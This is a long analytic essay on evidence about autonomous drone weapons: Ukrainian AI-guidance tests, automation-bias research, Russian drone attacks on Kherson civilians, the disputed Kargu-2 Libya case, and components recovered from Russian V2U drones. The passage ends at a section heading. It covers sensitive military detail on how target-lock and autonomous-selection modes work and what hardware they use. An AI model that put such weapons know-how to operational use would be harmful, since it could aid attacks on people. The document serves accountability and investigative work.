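This calculation counts a strike on whatever the pilot marked as a "hit", so striking a civilian van that the pilot mistook for an army one lowers the cost per hit just as striking a tank does. The cost per hit is also a reason to let software search for targets, because an army still pays for every drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked anything.

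### "A human still makes the decision"

In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January. The announcement gives neither the starting number nor the number of attempts, so the rise may come from more modules, better modules or both.

The ministry had just tested modules from seven companies together with Brave1, the government's cluster for defence technology. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A team passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement. The test was fairly easy to pass, since a module that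 hits on half its attempts would have an even chance of passing.

Drones passed the test by hitting the vehicle, and it is unclear whether a person or the software picked it. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that the drone had to acquire the target itself, while РБК-Україна's account describes only the strike as autonomous. If there was only one vehicle to aim at, the result would have been the same either way, and the test is little evidence of what would happen on a road with mixed traffic.

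The ministry's English text says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". LB.ua quotes looser Ukrainian wording, in which a human makes the decision on "застосування" (use or employment). Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) translates this as a decision to use "it", apparently the AI. РБК-Україна reports that soldiers will decide whether to use the function on particular missions.

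These readings differ in whether a person has to look at every target, which is necessary to approve each strike but not to approve the use of AI guidance for a mission. The British government's promise of "human control" was similarly ambiguous when Article 36 criticised it in 2013. The Ukrainian ministry probably means that a person approves every strike, since target lock normally requires a pilot to mark something, but its sentence in Ukrainian would also be true of an autonomous weapon that a commander had decided to launch.

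Ukraine's rules are also unclear. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages, yet also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ban is an internal instruction. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report, cites defence-industry sources saying that the authorities bar AI from the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, this rule would outlaw the modules the ministry is buying, so it presumably applies to confirming the target and not to steering towards it. The ministry did not answer questions about the legal position.

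Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment says in 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that his unit does not use drones that choose and hit targets without an operator, a practice consistent with such a rule.

### The tests without a pilot

Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026 and lost the post that summer, has described a different kind of drone, which chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. The tests targeted fuel storage and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on a later New York Times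 article. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same article, adds that there have been no reports of deaths from these attacks.

Fedorov also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He may have meant a test that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described to New Scientist. In Kokhanovskyy's account, a unit near Bakhmut sent ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Nobody had a link to the drones or saw any video from them.

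Piloted drones flown over the area afterwards showed that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and no recording shows the attacks, so the unit that launched the quadcopters had to infer what they had done from the damage, as an outside investigator would. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because artillery or an ordinary drone could have hit the same soldiers and truck near Bakhmut. Fedorov's remark adds little support unless he was speaking from separate knowledge.

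Kokhanovskyy says the army never took the method further. But outside experts describe a drone in regular use that seems to do much the same. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites analysts who say that Ukraine's Hornet drones identify and track targets autonomously after being launched towards a designated area. Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence company Janes said Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a general area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. He did not say whether a person approves each target over a data link. If nobody does, Ukrainian practice has already gone beyond the position that a human decides on each strike.

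Fedorov has argued openly for taking that step. Kramer reports in *Enter the killer robots* that Fedorov, in an interview while he was still minister, called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said the risks were "not as high as you think". His aides said the technology focuses mostly on military equipment rather than soldiers. That reduces the danger to civilians when the equipment looks distinctive, as a tank does. It protects them much less when the target is fuel storage, as in some of the Crimea strikes, because civilian and military fuel tanks can look alike.

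### One drone, two modes

The same airframe, camera and computer can be used for target lock and for autonomous selection, because in both modes the drone finishes the attack by keeping an object in view and steering towards it. In target lock, the pilot marks the object for the tracking software to follow. In an autonomous attack, recognition software marks it instead, after detecting and ranking objects, as it did in the ALMA flight.

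Like the recognition software in the ALMA drone, target locking can run on little processing power, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer popular with hobbyists, as a part of one of The Fourth Law's modules. Latent AI advertises one set of detection and tracking software for all three of its autonomy modes.

Software updates can change a drone's abilities after an army has bought it. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* says that TFL-1 supports over-the-air updates, and UNITED24 Media describes The Fourth Law's five-stage plan, which begins with terminal guidance and ends with autonomous take-off, landing and swarming. Neither source shows that a TFL-1 drone can already search for targets alone. But because the software can change, a contract for target-lock drones or a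 photograph of the hardware can't establish what the same drones will do a year later.

To find out which mode a drone used, an investigator would need to know the software version, whether it held a list of object classes, and which settings were active on that flight. A class list alone would not settle the question, because software that only suggests targets to a pilot also needs one. An antenna is evidence that a pilot could have been involved, but a drone with a link can still attack without waiting for a pilot's input. The most direct evidence would be a record of the pilot marking the target, with the time and the image, if one survived.

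### Is marking a target meaningful control?

With target lock, a person chooses the object to attack, whereas software selects the target when a drone is launched with only an area and a list of target classes. This satisfies one of Article 36's demands, a positive human action in each attack. Its demand for adequate information is harder to meet, and depends on whether the pilot identified the object or accepted the software's identification.

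Software increasingly helps identify targets. Kramer's profile of Fedorov describes recognition as the most helpful use of AI in Ukrainian weapons at that time, such as helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest. Because such a tank is hard to see, the pilot also has difficulty checking whether the software is right.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in an experiment described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

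If soldiers behave similarly, brief training is a worry. UAS Vision reports that new operators can learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds. That is an advantage in wartime, but ten seconds of training can teach operators which button to press without teaching them how a lock or a recognition model goes wrong.

A later experiment came closer to a drone pilot's situation. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), had participants tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice that was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decisions most of the time, and their accuracy dropped substantially. No lives were at stake in the simulation. Training might make pilots more likely to keep to their own judgement, but having only a few seconds to decide before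 a link fails might make them less likely to.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He told UNITED24 Media that operators almost always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI, and that a pilot who disagrees with the software and turns out to be right changes nothing. This overstates the case, because a pilot who refuses to attack a civilian car that the software has flagged can save the people in it. The experiments also don't bear directly on the simplest form of target lock, in which the pilot finds the object unaided and the software only steers, because the pilot has no machine identification to accept.

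Marking a target is therefore meaningful control when the pilot can see what the object is, or knows it from another source, and the drone strikes before that knowledge goes out of date. A pilot who marks a nearby tank in an open field has that control, while one who confirms a box around a few pixels a kilometre away has little. Both attacks fit the ministry's statement that a human decides. The ministry could make that statement more informative by publishing how often pilots reject a target that the software suggests. A rate close to zero would mean either that the software is hardly ever wrong or that the pilots are hardly checking it.

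## The Kherson drone attacks: how investigators prove that a person chose the target

Investigators have shown that Russian pilots near Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, repeatedly saw civilians on their screens and attacked them. Russian forces withdrew from the city to the opposite bank of the Dnipro River in November 2022, and since the summer of 2024 they have sent small drones across it almost daily. Much of the proof comes from the drones' video. A drone that selects its own target without a link to a pilot sends no video, so the Kherson attacks help show how much of the proof depends on a person watching.

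The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine in March 2022. Its report *They are hunting us*, dated 28 May 2025, covers Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. The report draws on 91 interviews, over 600 text posts and over 300 videos, 124 of which the Commission geolocated. Ukraine's Prosecutor General counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in the area between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

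The Commission's report to the UN General Assembly (2025), dated 21 October, extends the area to more than 300 kilometres across three regions. By then local authorities had counted over 200 dead and over 2,000 injured. The Commission had interviewed another 226 people and located 247 of more than 500 videos, but these totals include a separate investigation into deportations, so the evidence on drones is smaller.

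Many of the drones were commercial quadcopters, often made by the Chinese company DJI, that soldiers had altered to drop grenades or mines. Drones that explode on impact became more common during 2025. Both kinds sent live video to a pilot.

### What the pilot saw and did

Russian Telegram channels posted videos of the attacks. The Commission concluded that the videos could only have come from the attacking drones' original feeds. Many include the flight data that a DJI controller displays over the picture, which suggests that they were recorded from the pilot's screen. The people in the videos were visibly civilian, and most of the attacks took place in daylight.

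A video is weak evidence until investigators establish where and when it was filmed. For *Hunted From Above* (2025), a separate investigation of two riverside areas of Kherson, Human Rights Watch matched landmarks with satellite images, estimated the time of day from shadows and searched for earlier copies online. It documented 45 strikes and, in eight cases, matched witnesses' accounts with videos from the Telegram channels. A survivor's account and an attacker's video are independent evidence, so when they agree, neither is likely to be false.

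A drone's movements are evidence of how its pilot used the video feed. On 28 September 2024, a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old who was cycling to an appointment, for nearly 300 metres before dropping an explosive that injured her. At 15 km/h, she would have covered that distance in about 70 seconds. Human Rights Watch verified two videos from the drone, one of which shows it behind her for at least 13 seconds. A pilot who has followed a woman on a bicycle for over a minute is much less likely to have mistaken her for a soldier than one who attacks a second after noticing movement.

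The Commission describes other pilots who waited until a car had stopped and its passengers were opening the doors. In many attacks on houses, one drone broke a hole in the roof and a second dropped an explosive through it. Such timing is hard to explain unless a person understood what was happening below.

Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch, in an interview for Meduza's *Hunted in Kherson* (2025), distinguishes deliberate attacks, in which the pilot recognises a civilian and attacks anyway, from reckless ones, in which the pilot thinks the person might be a soldier but does not check. The law requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian unless they have evidence otherwise. Video can often distinguish the two kinds of attack, because it shows whether the pilot had reason to be unsure. But both terms are hard to apply if nobody was watching, because they describe what a pilot was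 thinking while looking at a particular person.

### From single strikes to a policy

The posts that came with the videos are evidence of the attackers' purpose and identity. One channel, with more than 50,000 followers and an official Russian registration, published videos and threats almost every day from the end of August 2024. Some posts included a map of a "red zone" of about 45.5 square kilometres, and others announced that any transport inside it was a legitimate target. Human Rights Watch points out that such posts are not lawful warnings, since civilians who stay in a dangerous area keep their protection.

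The channels named drone units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its "Dnepr" Group of Forces. They had the drones' footage, so the people running them were probably in the units or close to someone who was. That makes their posts stronger evidence than a claim alone, which anyone could make. The Commission confirmed that both formations were operating in the province. By October, it had identified individual pilots and traced the chain of command through the group's commander, Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, to General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff.

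The main evidence that the attacks followed a policy is that units in many places used the same methods for over a year. This took planning, crews and a steady supply of drones, and the Commission knew of no Russian attempt to stop the attacks. In July 2025, Teplinsky briefed the defence minister on a system for using the group's drones under "a unified plan" and tracking their use. If the system works as he described, Russia has records that could confirm or refute many of the findings.

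The Commission concluded in May that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and the crime against humanity of murder. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians in pursuit of a policy. The Commission also found that publishing the videos was a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity, and that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror. It said that Russian forces "may have committed" the crime against humanity of forcible transfer by driving people from their homes. In October it concluded that they had committed forcible transfer, and added a finding that they had committed the war crime of attacking civilian objects.

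### How strong the findings are

The Commission, which is not a court, uses "reasonable grounds to conclude" as its standard of proof, according to its 2023 United Nations report. Verified information meets this standard if it would lead an objective and ordinarily prudent observer to the same conclusion. According to another United Nations document, most international commissions of inquiry use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

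The 2025 reports don't restate the standard and use stronger language, saying for example that the evidence "leaves no doubt" about the attackers' intent. NDTV's *"Crimes Against Humanity": UN Experts On Russia's Drone Attack In Ukraine* calls such categorical wording unusual for this kind of inquiry. The wording seems justified when video shows a pilot following someone who is plainly a civilian. The finding of a policy requires more inference. Wille told Meduza that her organisation had searched Moscow's statements about operations in Kherson and found none that revealed what Russia was trying to achieve there.

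Russia does not recognise the Commission. It had left 35 of the Commission's written requests unanswered by October 2025, and 39 by the Commission's March 2026 report. Human Rights Watch sent Russia a summary of its findings in April 2025 and also received no answer. The investigators therefore had no Russian explanation of particular strikes to test against the evidence.

The Commission's investigators could visit the Ukrainian side of the river, where the drones struck, but not the Russian-held side, where the pilots and their records were. For the same reason, the Commission reached no conclusion on Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas. The people it interviewed about those areas had left and had not directly witnessed such attacks. The lack of a finding against Ukraine is not evidence that the allegations are false.

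Some of the targets may have been military. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Ukrainian forces have positions throughout Kherson, and it advises Ukraine to make any civilian vehicles it uses for military purposes distinguishable from others. The Commission found no sign of a military presence at or near the places it investigated. When the target was a cyclist or a marked ambulance, that finding and the video leave little doubt. An unmarked van is harder to judge because soldiers use vans too, and the video may establish only that the pilot was reckless.

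The attacks investigators studied are also not a random sample. Units post the videos they want people to see, and Human Rights Watch concentrated on strikes it had enough information about. Nobody can work out from this material what share of Russian drone flights targeted civilians. The war crimes findings don't depend on that share, because each deliberate attack on a civilian is a crime.

### The same attack without a video link

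If a drone with no link to the ground had selected one of Kherson's minibuses with its own software and attacked it, investigators would have lost some kinds of evidence and found others harder to interpret.

| Evidence | Piloted drone with a video link | Drone that selects its target without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the drone | Shows what the pilot could see | Nobody saw it live, and any recording is on the drone |
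| Footage posted by the unit | Connects the attack to the unit | None, unless another drone filmed the strike |
| Radio signals | Can show that a pilot was in contact | None to intercept |
| The drone's movements | Can show that a person pursued the target | May show only that software was tracking an object |
| Pattern of targets | Makes a series of accidents unlikely | May come from one repeated software error |
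| Launch site | Helps to identify the unit | Still helps to identify the unit |
| Orders and public threats | Support other evidence of intent | May be the main evidence of intent |
| Soldiers' testimony | Can cover what the pilot saw and decided | Can cover what the crew loaded, knew and expected |

If the drone had chosen its own target, the biggest loss for investigators would be the pilot's view. Nobody would have seen this minibus on a screen, and the unit would have no footage to post. Any camera recording would be in the onboard computer, if that survived. A second drone might film the strike, as observer drones filmed burning houses along the Dnipro, but its video would prove only that someone was watching, not that they chose the target or could have stopped the attack.

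The type of drone would also become weaker evidence. The Commission argues that there is no doubt about what the attackers knew, because all the types used in these attacks had live-streaming cameras. That is reasonable where videos of the attacks confirm it. Without footage, a camera in the wreckage shows only that someone could have been watching, because recognition software needs a camera too.

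Intercepted signals could help in other investigations, though the Commission does not list them among its sources. A video signal intercepted from a drone just before impact is good evidence that a pilot could see the target. The lack of an intercepted signal is poor evidence that software was in control, because the pilot may have been receiving clear video through a fibre-optic cable, without radio, or the receiver may have been too far away to pick up a transmission.

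A witness's account of a drone chasing a minibus down a street would not prove that a person had recognised the minibus, because tracking software could follow it too. If the drone waited for the passengers to open the doors, that would be harder to explain by software, so it would still be evidence of a pilot. A drone that flew straight at the minibus could have been controlled by a pilot or by software.

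Repeated attacks on minibuses would be ambiguous too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot has a 10% chance of mistaking a minibus for an army vehicle. If ten pilots each attack one and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten were mistaken is one in ten billion. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a recognition model has learned to label such minibuses as military. If it has, every drone carrying that model will tend to make the same mistake, so ten mistaken strikes are almost as likely as one. Pilots can also share an error, for example after a false briefing, but each still has a chance to notice it.

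A pattern of this kind can still incriminate the people who launch the drones. A commander who learns that the software has hit several minibuses, and sends it back to the same streets, knows that it is likely to do so again. Investigators would have to prove that the commander had learned of those strikes, which is harder when the drones send no video back to the unit.

Launch sites would still help investigators identify the unit, but not who chose the target. Residents of Kherson saw and heard the drones coming from the Russian side of the river, and the quadcopters' typical range of 5 to 25 kilometres limits where their pilots could have been.

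Orders and public statements would matter more if a drone chose its own targets, because people would decide only the area and the object class, both before launch. The red-zone posts specified an area on a map and an object class, "any transport". If a unit had loaded both into a drone, the posts would be strong evidence that the unit meant to hit civilian vehicles, even though nobody had seen the particular vehicle before the drone hit it.

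The Commission has already found intent in attacks without relying on a pilot's view. In October 2026 it reported on Russia's waves of drone and missile attacks on Ukraine's energy system. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure amount to crimes against humanity* describes the Commission's finding that the commanders knew how vital the heating facilities were to civilians in winter. The Commission also cited official declarations that the attacks would continue. Its report names President Vladimir Putin, two defence ministers and Gerasimov among those most responsible, according to Kottasová's *UN panel*.

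This kind of evidence is better than the Kherson videos for establishing the responsibility of people at the top, but it works partly because power stations don't move, so someone presumably chose the target before launch. The Commission only had to establish what that person knew and intended. If software found and struck a minibus on the road, investigators would first have to establish whether anyone had meant to attack minibuses.

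Human Rights Watch asks armies to keep flight logs and give investigators access to them. If a drone had no link to its operator, the part of the log covering target selection would exist only on the drone.

Soldiers' testimony could fill some of the gap. For its March 2026 report, the Commission interviewed 85 soldiers who had deserted from the Russian forces, so investigators can reach insiders without Russia's cooperation, though most of the soldiers testified about commanders' violence against their own men. A deserter or prisoner from a drone crew could say which area and object classes the crew had loaded, how old their reconnaissance was, and whether they knew the software had hit civilians before. They could not say from memory why the drone attacked one minibus and not another, because nobody in the crew would have seen it happen.

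## The Kargu-2 in Libya: autonomy inferred from what the weapon could do

In 2021, news outlets around the world reported that a drone in Libya might have hunted people without human control, and many called it the first such case. The reports were based on two sentences in a United Nations report, both of which would be true even if a person had chosen every target.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) monitors the arms embargo on the country for the Security Council. Its report of 8 March 2021 covers the end of a civil war. In April 2019, forces under Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey signed a military agreement with the government that November and then sent frigates, air defences, drones and advisers. The government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli.

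The Panel wrote in paragraph 63 that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal ...", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

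The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned defence company STM, is a quadcopter of about 7 kilograms that dives at its target and explodes. Crews can operate it manually or autonomously, according to KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster.

### What the Panel established

The Panel found that Turkey had broken the embargo by sending the Kargu-2 to Libya. Its table of violations lists the transfer as identified on 27 May 2020 and cites an annex, a one-page infographic about the weapon. Steve Trimble's article in Aviation Week includes a UN-credited picture of a Kargu-2. A picture can help prove which model reached Libya, but the drone looks the same whether it is operating autonomously or under an operator's control.

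The Panel published far more evidence about some of the ships that carried weapons to Libya than about any Kargu-2 attack. For one freighter, the Bana, it had testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board, tracking data and a receipt for fuel delivered in Tripoli. The difference probably reflects the Panel's task, which was to monitor the arms embargo. Turkey broke the embargo by delivering the Kargu-2, whichever mode crews later used, so the Panel had little need to find out how any particular attack happened.

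The sentence about programming has no footnote, although the next one, about electronic jamming, cites a confidential source. A general footnote two pages earlier lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two publications about Turkey's role, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A military source might have known how crews set up their weapons, so the Panel may have had better evidence than it published. But readers can't tell whether the claim about programming came from a military source or from the manufacturer's advertising.

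Someone could have written the description of the Kargu-2 as autonomous from its manufacturer's advertising alone. The manufacturer, STM, claimed that the drone used "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" against targets such as vehicles and people. The Independent reports that STM says the software classifies objects to select and engage targets.

### What it did not show

The Panel did not describe any particular attack by a Kargu-2. Its sentence about the retreating troops lists the weapons with "or", so it does not specify which ones were used against them. Turkey had also supplied Bayraktar TB-2s, larger drones that pilots fly by remote control, and the sentence would still be true if TB-2s had made every attack.

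A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one, and even an attack without a link would not prove that software selected the target. The drone could have used target lock or flown to fixed coordinates. Only the word "find" suggests that the weapon searched for its own targets, and the Panel used it to describe a capability.

"Fire, forget and find" also describes Israel's Harpy well, and may fit it better than the Kargu-2. The Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for radar transmitters. The Panel's table lists it among the weapons transferred to the government's side, with an identification date of 6 April 2020. The Panel does not mention the Harpy in its account of the fighting, so it is only possible that the phrase refers to it. But the sentence about programming covers "the lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a group and does not single out the Kargu-2.

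The date of any attack is uncertain too. Many articles placed it in March 2020, apparently because the offensive began then, although the retreat continued until June. The Independent reports that the experts thought the drone might have been operational since January. The 27 May date in the table is when the Panel identified the transfer, so it doesn't rule out earlier use.

The Panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The words "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the Panel says were defeated by a combination of drones and autonomous weapons. James Vincent of The Verge applied the words to Haftar's forces as a whole, in an otherwise careful article reprinted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website. Pantsir crews may well have died, but paragraph 64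 does not link any death to a Kargu-2, let alone to one in autonomous mode.

### How a capability became an event

The story reached a wide audience in late May 2021, after articles by the journalist David Hambling and by Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies unconventional weapons. Kallenborn's article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* (2021), answered the question in its title with "Quite possibly". But according to Gizmodo Australia, the article also called the drone's deployment "a new chapter in autonomous weapons", in which they use artificial intelligence to fight and kill people.

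Other outlets hedged inconsistently. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by saying that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed" in the next paragraph. The headline of Trimble's article said that Turkish drones had attacked "in autonomous mode", but his text said only that one "may have" done so. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the quoted phrase "autonomous mode" to the UN report, but the Panel's description of the attacks doesn't contain it.

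Some writers removed the doubt by shortening the quotation. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, a statement by a coalition campaigning for a treaty, quotes the Panel as writing that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The missing words include "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which allows for piloted drones. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* makes the same cut and concludes that autonomous weapons had become "a military reality" by 2021. A reader who saw only these versions would reasonably think the Panel had confirmed an autonomous attack.

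More careful accounts appeared within days. A New York Times article, archived by the AI Incident Database, noted that the Panel had not said whether there were any casualties and that the UN declined to comment. Despite its headline, bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) also acknowledged that the report did not explicitly establish a death. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, made the same point.

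### The Turkish denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks targets autonomously. He told Nikkei Asia, according to The EurAsian Times, that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the drone strikes. He said the autonomous technology only navigates and tells humans, animals and vehicles apart. If so, a person rather than the software selects the targets, and the Kargu-2 would not be an autonomous weapon.

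This account is hard to reconcile with STM's advertising, in which the software also selected targets. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities when selling it and to play them down after the UN report. A promotional video from August 2020 supports Güleryüz's version, since an operator selects the target and the drone performs only the final dive. But a video of one flight can't rule out a second mode. His remark about cancelling an attack also assumes a working link, but the Panel claimed the weapon could attack without one.

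İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attacked a target they could not identify with complete certainty. He also said that Turkey could field the autonomous capability "technologically", so his denial depends on soldiers following the procedure. He was describing Turkish practice, whereas the Panel was writing about Libyan government forces supported by Turkey and did not say who operated the Kargu-2s.

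Neither man released a flight log, a software setting or a crew statement. Like the advertising, the denials are weak evidence because they came from people with an interest in what others believed about the drone.

STM later advertised more autonomy. STM (2025) describes a video in which six Kargu drones detect a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, then divide the targets among themselves according to the warhead each drone carries. This makes an autonomous Kargu more plausible today, but it is not evidence of what the software could do in 2020.

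### Where the specialists disagreed

Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that machine-learning software took part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

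Kallenborn and McDonald were closer than this suggests. They agreed about the weapon's capability and disagreed about how much to read into the Panel's wording. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". For him, the open question was whether even one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans.

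UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* concluded that it was impossible to say whether the attack had crossed the threshold for autonomy. It noted that a drone whose software merely locked on to targets and tracked them would be more like a heat-seeking missile. The paper's guess was that the drones could pick out moving objects but could not set priorities among objectives or apply the law of war, which put them in a grey zone. The ICRC's definition is less demanding, and covers any drone that attacks the first person-shaped object it detects, however crude its software.

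The commentary has less support for calling the case proof that armies will use this technology whether or not it is ready. That would follow only if a crew had relied on the software to choose targets, which the commentary had just called impossible to establish. Its practical point, that an observer on the ground could not have told whether the drone had a link to a person, is stronger. Kallenborn agreed, telling The Verge that a "Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

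### Why ability does not show use

The Kargu-2 has two modes, so identifying the remains of one does not show whether an operator or software chose the target. For a weapon with only one mode, identifying the model also shows how it worked. An investigator who finds the remains of a landmine, for example, knows that the victim set it off, because a landmine has no operator who could have chosen the victim.

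The Kargu-2's autonomous mode shows that an autonomous attack was possible, but estimating how likely it was requires evidence about what the crews did. Suppose, as an invented example, that crews made 100 attacks with the drone and used the autonomous mode in 5 of them. If an investigator picked one attack at random, the chance that it was autonomous would be 5%, and confirming that the drone had the mode would not change that. If crews had used the mode in 95 of the attacks, the chance would be 95%, even though the drone, its software and its brochure would be the same.

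A reason to give up the link would be evidence for an autonomous attack. In Ukraine that reason is heavy jamming by both sides. The only jamming described in paragraphs 63 and 64 is by the government's side, which used a Turkish system called Koral against Haftar's drones and air defences. If Haftar's forces were not jamming the Kargu-2's link, its crews had less to gain from attacking without one. They might still have lost contact behind buildings or hills, and Haftar's forces may have had jammers that the Panel didn't mention there, so the lack of reported jamming by Haftar's forces only slightly weakens the case for an autonomous attack.

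The Panel published no flight settings, crew testimony or files from a wreck for the Kargu-2, any of which would have been better evidence. Investigators have since recovered such files from Russian drones.

### A first that keeps moving

The Libyan attack was the first of its kind only if software chose the target and no earlier weapon counts as having done so. If told that the UN had revealed an autonomous attack, many specialists would not have thought it new, because the Harpy was already decades old. Axios avoided this objection by making a narrower claim, that this was the first known time an autonomous weapon based on machine learning had been used to kill. That claim also requires evidence that someone died and that the software used machine learning to select them.

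No later official report appears to have settled the case, although the UN Panel of Experts on Libya was still reporting to the Security Council in December 2024. The press did not treat Libya as the established first case either. In June 2026, New Scientist ran the headline "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time", as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records. The article was about the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. The claim made a month later about Zaporizhzhia was narrower and concerned only the first documented deaths of civilians.

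## The V2U and other Russian weapons: what a recovered computer proves

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the defence ministry's intelligence agency, takes captured Russian weapons apart and publishes pictures of what is inside. It has reported Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the V2U loitering munition, a modified Shahed attack drone and a new cruise missile. These finds are good evidence that Russia can obtain the computers and builds them into weapons, but much weaker evidence that the weapons choose their own targets.

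### The V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven drone that carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead and is launched from a catapult by its crew. It was first known to be used in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence published its findings on the drone on 9 June 2025.

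*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that most of the parts were Chinese, including the engine, satellite-navigation module, rangefinder and solid-state drive. The image sensor came from Sony of Japan, a relay from TE Connectivity, which the agency lists as Irish, and the Jetson Orin from the United States. A modem had a Russian label but Chinese components, and used a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator.

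A carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop connected the Jetson to its power supply and camera. Long War Journal and Tom's Hardware identify the board as the A603, but the agency's statement, as Hubina quotes it, calls it the A203. The electronics retailer DFRobot sells the A603 for two Jetson Orin models and suggests using it in home robots, advertising displays and classrooms. The discrepancy would matter to anyone tracing the board, because an enquiry about the wrong model would lead to the wrong buyers, but it doesn't affect what the drone could do.

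The agency said that the drone's key feature was "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". It was more cautious about navigation, and only assumed that the drone compares camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. According to Long War Journal, the agency suggested that these photographs were on the 128-gigabyte drive. It would not have needed to assume how the drone navigates if it had read the photographs from the drive, so it had probably not read the drive, or preferred not to reveal its contents. The basis for its firmer claim about target selection is therefore unclear. The agency may have had other evidence, such as prisoners' accounts, but neither article mentions any.

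A pilot can also fly the V2U by live video over the LTE mobile-phone network. So even if the drone's software can select targets, a person may have selected them on a given flight.

### The Shahed MS001 and the S-71M missile

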